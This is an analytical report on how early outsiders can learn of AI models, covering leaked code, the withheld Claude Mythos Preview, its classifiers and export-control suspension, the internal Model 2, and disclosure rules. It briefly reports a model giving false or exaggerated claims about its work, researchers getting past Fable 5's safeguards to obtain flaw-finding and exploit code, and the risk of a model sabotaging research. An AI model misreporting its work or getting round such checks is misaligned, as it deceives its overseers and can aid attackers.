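The main limit of this evidence is that code can show that engineers built a function, but not that the model performs it reliably. Suppose a background assistant decides every 15 minutes whether to act, or 40 times in a ten-hour day. If 1% of its decisions are wrong, the user sees a mistake every two and a half days on average. At 0.1%, the user sees one every 25 days. People would probably find the less reliable version annoying and turn it off, yet both versions could use identical code to wake the model and carry out its decisions.

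Ordinary software has less of this problem. If the code for an automatic colour theme works in testing, it will probably work for customers. Anthropic added such a theme to Claude Code on 16 April, and its flag appeared only twice in the leaked code. Flags are therefore a better guide to interface changes than to features that need good judgement from the model.

Anthropic designed Duet around Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September. It had released three other versions of Opus since the leak. Duet also has a dedicated classifier that checks its messages for sensitive information. Anthropic may have been waiting for a model with good enough judgement, for the safeguards, or for a good moment to launch, but the code from March doesn't show which.

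The leaked files contained a rare measure of reliability. According to *Inside Claude Code*, a version of an unreleased model made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, up from 16.7% for an earlier version. That figure is more useful for judging a background assistant than the 154 mentions of KAIROS, because an agent that works unsupervised has to report truthfully what it did.

### Features found in ordinary app updates

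People who inspect app updates usually have less information than the readers of Claude Code's source. They can find menu text, icons and code behind remote flags, and can sometimes make a hidden screen appear, but they cannot recover what the build software deleted.

In early May 2026, people inspecting Claude's desktop and mobile apps found traces of an assistant called "Orbit" that would prepare daily briefings from services such as Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar. Some expected Anthropic to announce it at a developer conference on 6 May. Duet, which does much the same job, opened its waitlist 168 days after the conference. As with Apple's first announcement of its new Siri, the traces were a good guide to what the product would do but not to when it would arrive.

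Inspectors found a similar feature, "Proactive Assistance", in Google's app at about the same time, so outsiders had signs by May that two competitors were working on assistants that start tasks unprompted. When Duet appeared, *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent* (Schoon, 2026) compared it with OpenAI's dots and another rival called Muse. Similar traces at several companies are better evidence of where products are heading than a single flag, because a company can more easily abandon a feature that its competitors aren't also building.

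## A finished model held back: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published detailed test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a working model, but gave access only to selected organisations. The results gave outsiders evidence of how well the model performed, which Claude Code's leaked source had not done for the features it revealed. Nine weeks later the public got a newer model of about the same ability, but Mythos Preview itself never went on general release.

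### From internal use to public access

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| March | A data leak reveals that the model exists | 5 to 35 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and starts a restricted release | 42 |
| 16 April | Anthropic puts a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, on general release | 51 |
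| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 goes on general release | 105 |
| 12 June | A US export-control order leads Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 | 108 |
| 1 July | Public access to Fable 5 returns | 127 |

Anthropic gave the first date in the model's system card. Early signs during training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous behaviour before allowing widespread use by staff. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that the magazine broke the news of the model's existence in March, after the leak. Outsiders therefore learned of the model between one and five weeks before Anthropic officially announced it.

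Mythos Preview has no holding time of its own because it never reached general release. For models of its class, the holding time was 105 days (42 of internal use and 63 of restricted release), about half as long as OpenAI held GPT-4.

Anthropic was still improving the model for part of this time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one checkpoint before the announcement and later received a newer one, which was better at attacking simulated computer networks, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

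Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and published a chart showing that it fell short of the withheld model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported. Companies seldom let customers see how far the product on sale is behind their best model.

### Why Anthropic withheld it, and who could use it

Anthropic held the model back mainly because of its skill at breaking into software. With little or no human help, it could find flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers didn't know about, and write programs that exploited them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes one flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and another in the video software FFmpeg that five million automated tests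 had missed.

Mythos Preview was much better than the previous model, Opus 4.6, at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. After Mozilla fixed them, Anthropic turned the task into a test with 250 trials on the version that still had the flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably and could exploit four separate bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. However, the test left out some of the browser's defences, including the one that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so success did not mean a complete break-in.

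Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, did not require it to withhold the model. Studying those rules would not have helped a forecaster predict the decision.

Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, a competitor. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined. Participants could use the model only for security work. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, although Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

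Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its page for the current restricted model. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

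### What had to change before the public release

The April system card was a good forecast of the June product. Anthropic wrote that it was developing safeguards for its next generally available models, which would block clearly harmful security requests and many of the riskier ones that also have legitimate uses. Anthropic monitored Glasswing partners' requests but did not block them.

On 9 June Anthropic launched a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners. The company said partners would find Mythos 5 "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" its predecessor in most cases. The public thus got the ability Anthropic had withheld in April, but in a different model and without the parts that had worried the company most.

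Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. They look for content about computer security, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. The system card also lists help with building advanced AI models as a target. When a classifier is triggered, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

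The company chose to make the classifiers too strict rather than too lenient, and most biology and chemistry questions went to the older model. On security tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Customers with large programming projects got nearly everything Mythos 5 could do, but biologists got very little of the improvement.

In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on these defences. Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a whole class of forbidden tasks, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. These results suggest that the safeguards were strong, but releasing the model took work unrelated to its intelligence.

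Price mattered too. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic still expected more demand than it could easily serve, so it planned to include the model in subscriptions only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy extra credits until the company had enough computing capacity.

### The export-control suspension

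Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had worded requests in a way that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models on the market could do the same. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

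Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is the right one for judging danger, because a jailbreak that unlocks only what other public models already do adds little to an attacker's abilities. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after three days of public access and a 19-day suspension. Counting to that return instead of the first release raises the 105 days to 127. The suspension did not affect competitors' models, and a forecaster could not have predicted it from Anthropic's code or test scores.

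### How far above the trend it was

Anthropic combines results from many benchmarks into one index, which puts models and tests on a common scale of difficulty. Its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. Dividing one by the other gives

5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years,

so the model arrived about five months ahead of schedule. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only 1 point above the trend. That is less than a month's progress and within the margin of error.

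Anthropic also compared how fast its models improved before and after a chosen break in the trend. With the break at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The second factor is so much larger because nearly all of the gain then falls in the two months before the Mythos announcement, a period so short that one unusual model at the end can produce almost any slope.

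The index was also less precise for Mythos Preview than for earlier models, because few of the tests were hard enough to challenge it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had similar trouble. It estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. For an early version of Mythos Preview, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

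The next model in the class offered a good check on whether progress had sped up. Anthropic's June system card gives Mythos 5 a score of 161.29, compared with 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. The gain was 2.4 points in 63 days, and the old trend would have produced

13.6 × 63/365 ≈ 2.3 points.

Such a close match is partly luck, since both scores could be off by several points. But it fits Anthropic's conclusion that the old trend had "simply shifted up" in a single jump. METR also tested Mythos 5 and found its results consistent with progress roughly on trend.

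### Faster research, a larger model or favourable tests

The most consequential explanation would be that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, so that each model helped produce the next one sooner. Anthropic rejected this explanation after interviewing the researchers involved, who said they had made the key advances without much help from AI. The company kept the details secret, so outsiders had to take much of this on trust, although it gave external reviewers more information.

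Mythos Preview may have helped more with later models. On average, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Some employees claimed early on that the model had made major discoveries by itself, but Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was smaller than they had thought, or different in kind.

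Mythos Preview's larger size is a simpler explanation. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, argued that Opus 4.7 supports this explanation because the smaller model stayed on the old line. The nine-day gap between the two models is too short to prove much, since Anthropic probably trained them at overlapping times. Opus 4.8 is better evidence because it came out in late May and was still on the old line, while Mythos 5 stayed above it. A general improvement in training methods should have helped both families. However, Anthropic's unnamed research advance could be what made a larger model worthwhile, in which case both explanations would be right.

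Sceptics could instead attribute the jump to the choice of tests, since most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are the company's own, and it named their selection as its greatest uncertainty. Outside tests also showed a jump, at least in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

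AISI had estimated in February that the length of security tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than that estimate implied. But the jump did not appear everywhere. On a security benchmark run by Microsoft, Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the earlier trend predicted, according to pointestimate, in *How good is Mythos?*

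Favourable tests may have exaggerated the jump, but they cannot explain all of it. The evidence fits a one-off step specific to the new class of models, and their size is the most likely cause. In June 2026, a good forecast would have started from the new, higher level and assumed the old rate of improvement. A forecaster who projected the 4.3-fold speed-up would have expected Mythos 5 to gain more than 11 points in those 63 days, but it gained 2.4.

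### When other companies' public models caught up

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos* (Buntz, 2026) compares the companies' published scores on nine tests. Mythos Preview led on six and was roughly level on the others. The table shows five of the nine.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
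|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 77.8% | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 56.8% | 41.4% | 46.9% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 83% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 79.6% | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.5% | 93.6% | 94.2% |

Buntz warned that such comparisons are imprecise, and the small gaps in the last three rows mean little. But the 19-point gap in programming is too large to dismiss.

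AISI's results were closer. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were effectively tied in its first round of tests. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview then completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the models were equally good, Mythos Preview would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. It was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks were small and had no active defenders, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

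Epoch AI's public index allows a broader comparison. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more powerful version of GPT-5.5, scored 159 in late April, with a plausible range of about 155 to 161, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. In June, Fable 5 scored 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro 160, ProPakistani reported. The best models on this index have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point represents less than a month of progress. (Mythos 5 also scored about 161 on Anthropic's index, but that index uses different tests and the match is a coincidence.) Fable 5 is at least as capable overall as Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.5 Pro had probably nearly matched Mythos Preview by the end of April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced the withheld model and nine weeks after its staff first used it.

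The public had to wait until Fable 5 in June for a model that could match Mythos Preview at difficult programming. GPT-5.5 did not match it at writing exploits either. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the security trend, compared with seven months for Mythos Preview. Astra did not close that gap for the public in September, because OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest security functions too.

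Anthropic has since made some of the withheld ability available to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available from 1 September. That was 147 days after the April announcement. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code. Only vetted users can get the full security skills of the current model, Mythos 5.2.

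A single figure for Mythos Preview's capability lead would therefore be misleading. Counting from 7 April, the lead was about three weeks for general ability, nine weeks for programming, and at least five months for writing exploits.

### What a delay achieves

The best-known precedent is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI first published only a small version, citing the risk that people would use the model to produce misleading text, then released larger versions in stages until the full model came out that November. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from the public altogether. OpenAI held GPT-2 back as a general precaution, without knowing what it might do, while Anthropic had a list of real flaws that its model had found. The public could eventually download GPT-2 itself,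 but instead of Mythos Preview it got a successor with some skills blocked.

Anthropic did not expect to hold back the ability for long. It wrote in April that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about what a company gains in the meantime. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar ability. They might build their own model, steal one, copy one through its answers, or wait for a competitor's release. In Commey's model, a group has a constant chance per unit of time, λ, of obtaining such a substitute. The probability that it has one by time t is

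P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt),

and the average wait is 1/λ. If there are several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up.

Commey assumes, for illustration, a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for the many scattered people who defend software.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Has a substitute after 63 days | After one year |
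|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 15% | 61% |
| Scattered defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 11% | 50% |

On these assumptions, a nine-week delay holds back almost everyone. After a year, most sophisticated attackers have a substitute, but half the defenders still don't. A long restriction can therefore hurt defenders more than the sophisticated attackers it is meant to stop. It does hold back casual attackers, whose rate of finding a substitute is close to zero, so a public release without safeguards would give them nearly the whole benefit of the model.

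Project Glasswing was a defender-first window, a period in which chosen defenders have the model before the public does. In Commey's model, the window helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. For a window of length τ, the chance of this is

[μ/(μ + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate and μ is the rate at which the chosen defenders finish their work. Commey sets μ at 2.5 a year, an average of about five months. A 63-day window then succeeds only 33% of the time, compared with 70% for a full year. But Fable 5's classifiers kept the dangerous security skills from ordinary users after 9 June, so for those skills the window stayed open much longer than 63 days.

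The arrival of GPT-5.5 shows a weakness in applying Commey's model to this case. At Commey's rate of 0.95, a substitute has only a 4% chance of appearing within 16 days, but GPT-5.5, a near-substitute in general ability, appeared in that time. Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders obtain substitutes independently. When a competitor releases a model to the public, both groups can start using it the same day, and the defenders' only remaining advantage is the repairs they have already made.

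## Models kept inside companies: disclosures and estimates of their lead

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model that it did not plan to release in any form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from all its models, covered two unreleased ones, called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely even inside the company. Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the document.

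### Why Anthropic kept Model 2

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff already used Model 2 heavily for coding, running agents and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it regularly trains and tests but doesn't intend to release. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had been a finished model that Anthropic considered too risky to sell widely.

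Outsiders suggested other motives. thezvi thought Model 2 might be specialised for Anthropic's own tasks, too dangerous to release, or too helpful to competitors, and added that weak demand for Fable 5 gave the company less reason to sell something stronger. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, cites figures from the payments company Ramp in which Fable 5 made up only 11.4% of model spending.

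吕 also saw the disclosure as a message to investors, since the market expected Anthropic to go public that October and a stronger unreleased model implied that the company was still ahead. That is plausible, but a company mainly trying to impress investors would have had little reason to play down the size of the improvement, as Anthropic did.

### How far ahead it was

Anthropic published two measurements of Model 2 that give rather different impressions. One is CoBench, a set of 449 problems that the company's engineers had faced and solved. The model gets a copy of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at the time, and has to find the root cause. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

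The gap between Model 2 and Mythos 5 is equivalent to about 56 problems. If each answer is simply right or wrong and the problems are independent, the typical random error in that gap is

√[(0.628 × 0.372 + 0.503 × 0.497) / 449] ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

The actual gap of 12.5 points is nearly four times as large, so luck probably doesn't explain it. But CoBench measures a narrow skill. Mythos 5 scored lower on it than Mythos Preview despite being slightly better overall. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

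The other measurement is Anthropic's general capability index, on which Model 2 was about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. At the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, the lead was worth

1.5 / 13.6 × 365 ≈ 40 days.

thezvi also read the figure as about a month of progress, but guessed that it was too low because Anthropic had probably not trained Model 2 in general skills it didn't need. The CoBench score gives that guess some support. thezvi went further and presumed that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes, because Anthropic had compared it with the very large jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's point, however, was that Model 2 was a smaller step than that, which sets an upper limit on the improvement and no lower one.

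### What Anthropic released next

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 eighteen days after the disclosure and stated in their system card that neither was Model 1 or Model 2. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on the index, 2.5 points above Mythos 5's 159.46, so it seems to have improved on Mythos 5 by more than Model 2 had. Opus 5, which was already on sale, scored 1.3 points above Mythos 5.

These comparisons are rough. Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds models to the index, so gains measured on the August and September versions are not exactly comparable. The score for Mythos 5.1 alone could plausibly be anywhere from 158 to 169. On CoBench, which used a larger set of problems than in August, Mythos 5.1 beat Mythos 5 but scored slightly below Opus 5. Model 2 may therefore have stayed ahead at Anthropic's own engineering work after public models had caught up with it in general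 ability.

The *Risk Report* describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so staff presumably had Model 2 by then. Fable 5.1 went on sale 48 days later. If it was the first public model to match Model 2, the capability lead was 48 days plus however long staff had already been using Model 2. A forecaster who expected Anthropic to release a product about as strong as Model 2 within a few months would have been right, even though the next product was not Model 2 itself.

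The disclosed information was already 30 days old when it was published, which is three-quarters of the 40 days of progress that the index gain represented.

### What an insider knows early

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimated the information advantage of working inside an AI company by comparing a job at a leading developer with staying outside but knowing everything an outsider will know n months from now. Shlegeris guessed that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if n were 2.5. Company staff Shlegeris had asked gave similar answers, though nobody had surveyed them properly.

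The estimate compares an employee with an outsider who often talks to people at these companies and hears their rumours. Someone who reads only public announcements would be further behind. Companies also keep some projects secret from most of their own staff. Buck thinks a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway between that outsider's and the chief executive's. If the whole gap can fairly be measured in months, the chief executive is less than five months ahead of the outsider.

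Much of this advantage comes from inside knowledge rather than stronger models. Buck considers knowledge of a company's safety work the most valuable, including how it trains a model's character and how its managers react to signs of misbehaviour. Early knowledge of what new models can do ranks lower, and technical secrets rank lowest, partly because openly available models are not far behind. An employee could therefore be 2.5 months ahead in Buck's sense even at a company that released every model on the day it was finished.

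On capabilities, Buck argues that competition has ended delays as long as those of GPT-4 and o1. Buck counts ten months for o1, from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name Q*, to its release in September 2024. That period includes development, so OpenAI probably held a finished o1 for less time. Even with Mythos Preview, outsiders could read Anthropic's test results about a month after its staff began using the model.

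Insiders can also misjudge what they have. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised the people who built it. Most employees of American AI companies, like most outsiders, did not expect the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 to be as good as it was. An employee also sees only one company's secrets. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which are useful for predicting AI progress, before DeepMind published them. A DeepMind employee would not have learned that from inside the company.

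### Whether private leads will grow

Acharya and Delaney, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in 2025 that companies were increasingly keeping systems well ahead of public ones for internal use. They worried that these systems could help build their own successors, compounding the companies' advantage. Stix and co-authors raised a similar concern that year in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. But Acharya and Delaney's main example, OpenAI's Olympiad model, cannot establish a trend by itself, and they gave no figure for how far internal systems usually lead public ones.

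Buck expects the insiders' advantage to shrink at first, but agrees that it could grow later if a company's AI sped up its research and gave it a secure lead. That growth would depend on the company deciding to withhold the results, as well as on faster research.

Suppose two companies start level, each gaining 13.6 index points a year. One then doubles its pace by using its own models and stops releasing them. After a year it is 13.6 points ahead, and its competitor needs another year to reach that level. If the faster company instead releases each model after 2.5 months, the public is never more than 2.5 months behind, but the difference in ability during those months is 5.7 points, up from 2.8 at the original pace. Faster progress can therefore double the lead in ability without lengthening the delay before release, which is why Buck warns that two months of inside information would be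 worth much more if progress sped up.

Anthropic did not think its research had reached that doubled pace. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk report* (2026) noted that the company was less sure of this than before because its best internal tests could no longer keep up with its models. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, but admitted that its indicators lag and could miss a very recent speed-up. METR examined that model before release and judged it probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much Mythos Preview was helping them. The companies' published evidence does not yet show the self-reinforcing process that would make leads grow, though it is a reasonable worry.

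### What AI researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, 4 expected public release, and 6 gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company or on governments.

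Twelve of the 25 mentioned competitive advantage as a reason for keeping models internal, since selling a model that does AI research would help rivals catch up. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, because a chip that is serving customers cannot also run experiments. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that were right, selling access would be the better use of the computing only if customers would pay more than ten times its cost.

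Ten participants saw pressure on AI companies to release such models, because the companies have to keep showing investors that revenue is growing. Seven thought governments might step in to stop companies from keeping the models to themselves. Another researcher expected companies to compromise by keeping their largest model and selling cheaper ones trained on its output.

The sample is too small to give a precise estimate of how common each view is. If the 20 were randomly selected from all AI researchers, the true share expecting secrecy could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and the share expecting release from about 8% to 42%. Fourteen people took a definite side, with ten expecting secrecy and four expecting release. If opinion were evenly divided, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time.

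The 20 were also not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 86% did not take part. They found some participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and ten through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. People who have thought hard about AI automating research may be unusually likely to expect companies to guard such AI. The paper also gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the broader prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research abilities for themselves.

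The interviews therefore suggest that, a year before Model 2, well-informed researchers already considered secrecy a serious possibility and could give practical reasons for it. The interviews include no estimates of how likely a company is to withhold a given model or how many months ahead that model would be. Anthropic's actions in 2026 fit both of the main answers, since it kept Model 2 for its own researchers and then sold a different model that did about as well on general tests.

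### Two meanings of "internal deployment"

Estimates of the lead also depend on which models count as internally deployed. Stix and co-authors count a system only if it is available "exclusively for the developing organization". In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves out models that do sensitive work inside a company but are also available outside it. They count any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", which include AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the systems that models run on. They prefer the term "unreleased models" for models only the developer can use.

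| Case | Stix and co-authors | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 in August 2026 | Counts | Counts |
| Mythos 5 in August 2026, used by Anthropic's staff and by outside partners | Does not count | Counts |
| A hypothetical unreleased model that staff use only to draft emails | Counts | Does not count |

The choice of definition can change an estimate severalfold. If a company's researchers rely on one private model that is three months ahead of anything on sale and two models that are already public, the average lead of its internally deployed models is three months under the narrower definition. It is one month under the broader one, which also counts the two public models, with no lead. The definitions also differ on when an internal deployment ends. Mythos Preview stopped being one under Stix and co-authors' definition after 42 days, when outside partners got access, but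 under Charnock and colleagues' definition it remained one for as long as Anthropic's researchers kept using it.

Each definition suits a different question. Charnock and colleagues have good reason to include public models when the subject is safety, because a model that secretly sabotages its developer's research is just as dangerous if customers can use it too. Models available only inside the company matter more for forecasting what the public will get next. Neither definition fully captures a public model that staff run with far more computing power than customers can buy. OpenAI's o3 preview showed that extra computing power can raise scores considerably, so a company might have a lead without having an unreleased model.

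### Disclosures that would reveal a lead

Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions for developers about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models. Four of the questions would help outsiders to estimate a lead:

- Is the internal model a variant of a public one, or something separate?
- How does it score on a few public benchmarks relevant to AI research?
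- In which areas do its abilities differ from those of public models?
- What share of the company's internal computing goes to internal models?

The answers would be most useful together. A benchmark gap measures the lead, and how the model relates to existing products may indicate whether the company could sell it soon. A sudden shift of computing towards internal use could be an early sign that AI is taking over more of the research.

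The list leaves out the date when staff began using a model, which is the most useful fact for measuring holding time. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority than questions about its tasks and supervision. That order makes sense for a paper about safety, but a forecaster would want the date first, because even an exact measure of a model's ability doesn't show how long the company has had it.

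Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. Without that second condition, a report covering only the models in use that day would often miss short leads. A model kept private for 48 days would appear in one only about 53% of the time.

Companies have good reason to resist publishing the share of computing they devote to internal work, since it could reveal a new training run long before release and might prompt rivals to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rounded or delayed figures and giving the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. Delay would protect the company, but it would also make the figures much less useful for forecasting if leads last only a few months.

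### What the laws require

Existing rules concentrate on catastrophic risk. They give regulators some information about internal models and the public much less.

| Rule | For the public | For regulators |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework explaining how the company manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | A summary every three months of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
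| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | A similar framework | A confidential summary every three months of risks from internal use |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | No specific information about internal use | A report on each model, including how the company uses it to develop, oversee or test other models |

As Charnock and colleagues describe these requirements, a company could meet all of them without telling the public that a stronger model exists. SB 53 requires companies to explain how they decide whether to use a model extensively in-house, but the explanation need not name any model. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal models a company should disclose.

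Accidents can lead companies to disclose more about their unreleased models. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the EU code allows between two and 15 days depending on severity. These reports go to the authorities, but companies sometimes also publish an account. Before Anthropic described Model 2, it had said that an unreleased model was responsible for one of several breaches during its security tests, according to SiliconANGLE.

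The public learned about Model 2 because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to covering internal models in its risk reports if they may pose dangers beyond those of its public models. OpenAI's equivalent policy applies to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. Companies can rewrite these policies at any time and decide what to leave out of what they publish. Anthropic, for example, removed many of its measurements of research speed from the public version of its *Risk Report*.

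Outsiders have limited ability to check what remains. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions, but reviewers who work from a company's own account cannot discover a model the account omits. Direct access provides stronger evidence. For an earlier study covering February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models, which allowed an outside group to compare private systems across companies for the first time.

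## How release pace and the lead over public models are measured

The simplest measure of release pace is the number of days between one model and the next. The median gap across the industry was 37.5 days in 2023, 13.5 in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 11 in 2026 up to late April, according to ARK Invest, an American investment firm that used release data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. ARK sells funds that invest in new technology, so it has an interest in showing rapid progress. That is a good reason to ask which models it counted, though anyone can check the release dates themselves. The 2026 figure also covers less than four months, so it is probably based on only about ten gaps.

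### What counts as a release

A company's measured release pace can triple if the analyst changes the counting rule. Epoch AI's table of model scores includes ten OpenAI models released in the 161 days between 13 November 2025 and 23 April 2026. Four reasonable counting rules each give a different pace for that period.

| Rule | Releases counted | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count every named model | 10 | 18 days |
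| Count models released on the same day once | 6 | 32 days |
| Also leave out the small "mini" and "nano" models | 5 | 40 days |
| Also leave out GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model | 4 | 54 days |

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced two names for one underlying model on 9 November, as with version 5.1. Counting both names as releases adds a gap of zero days to the average time between releases. Anthropic also lowered the price and made the model up to 30% faster. A count of releases leaves out these changes, though they may matter more to some customers than a new name.

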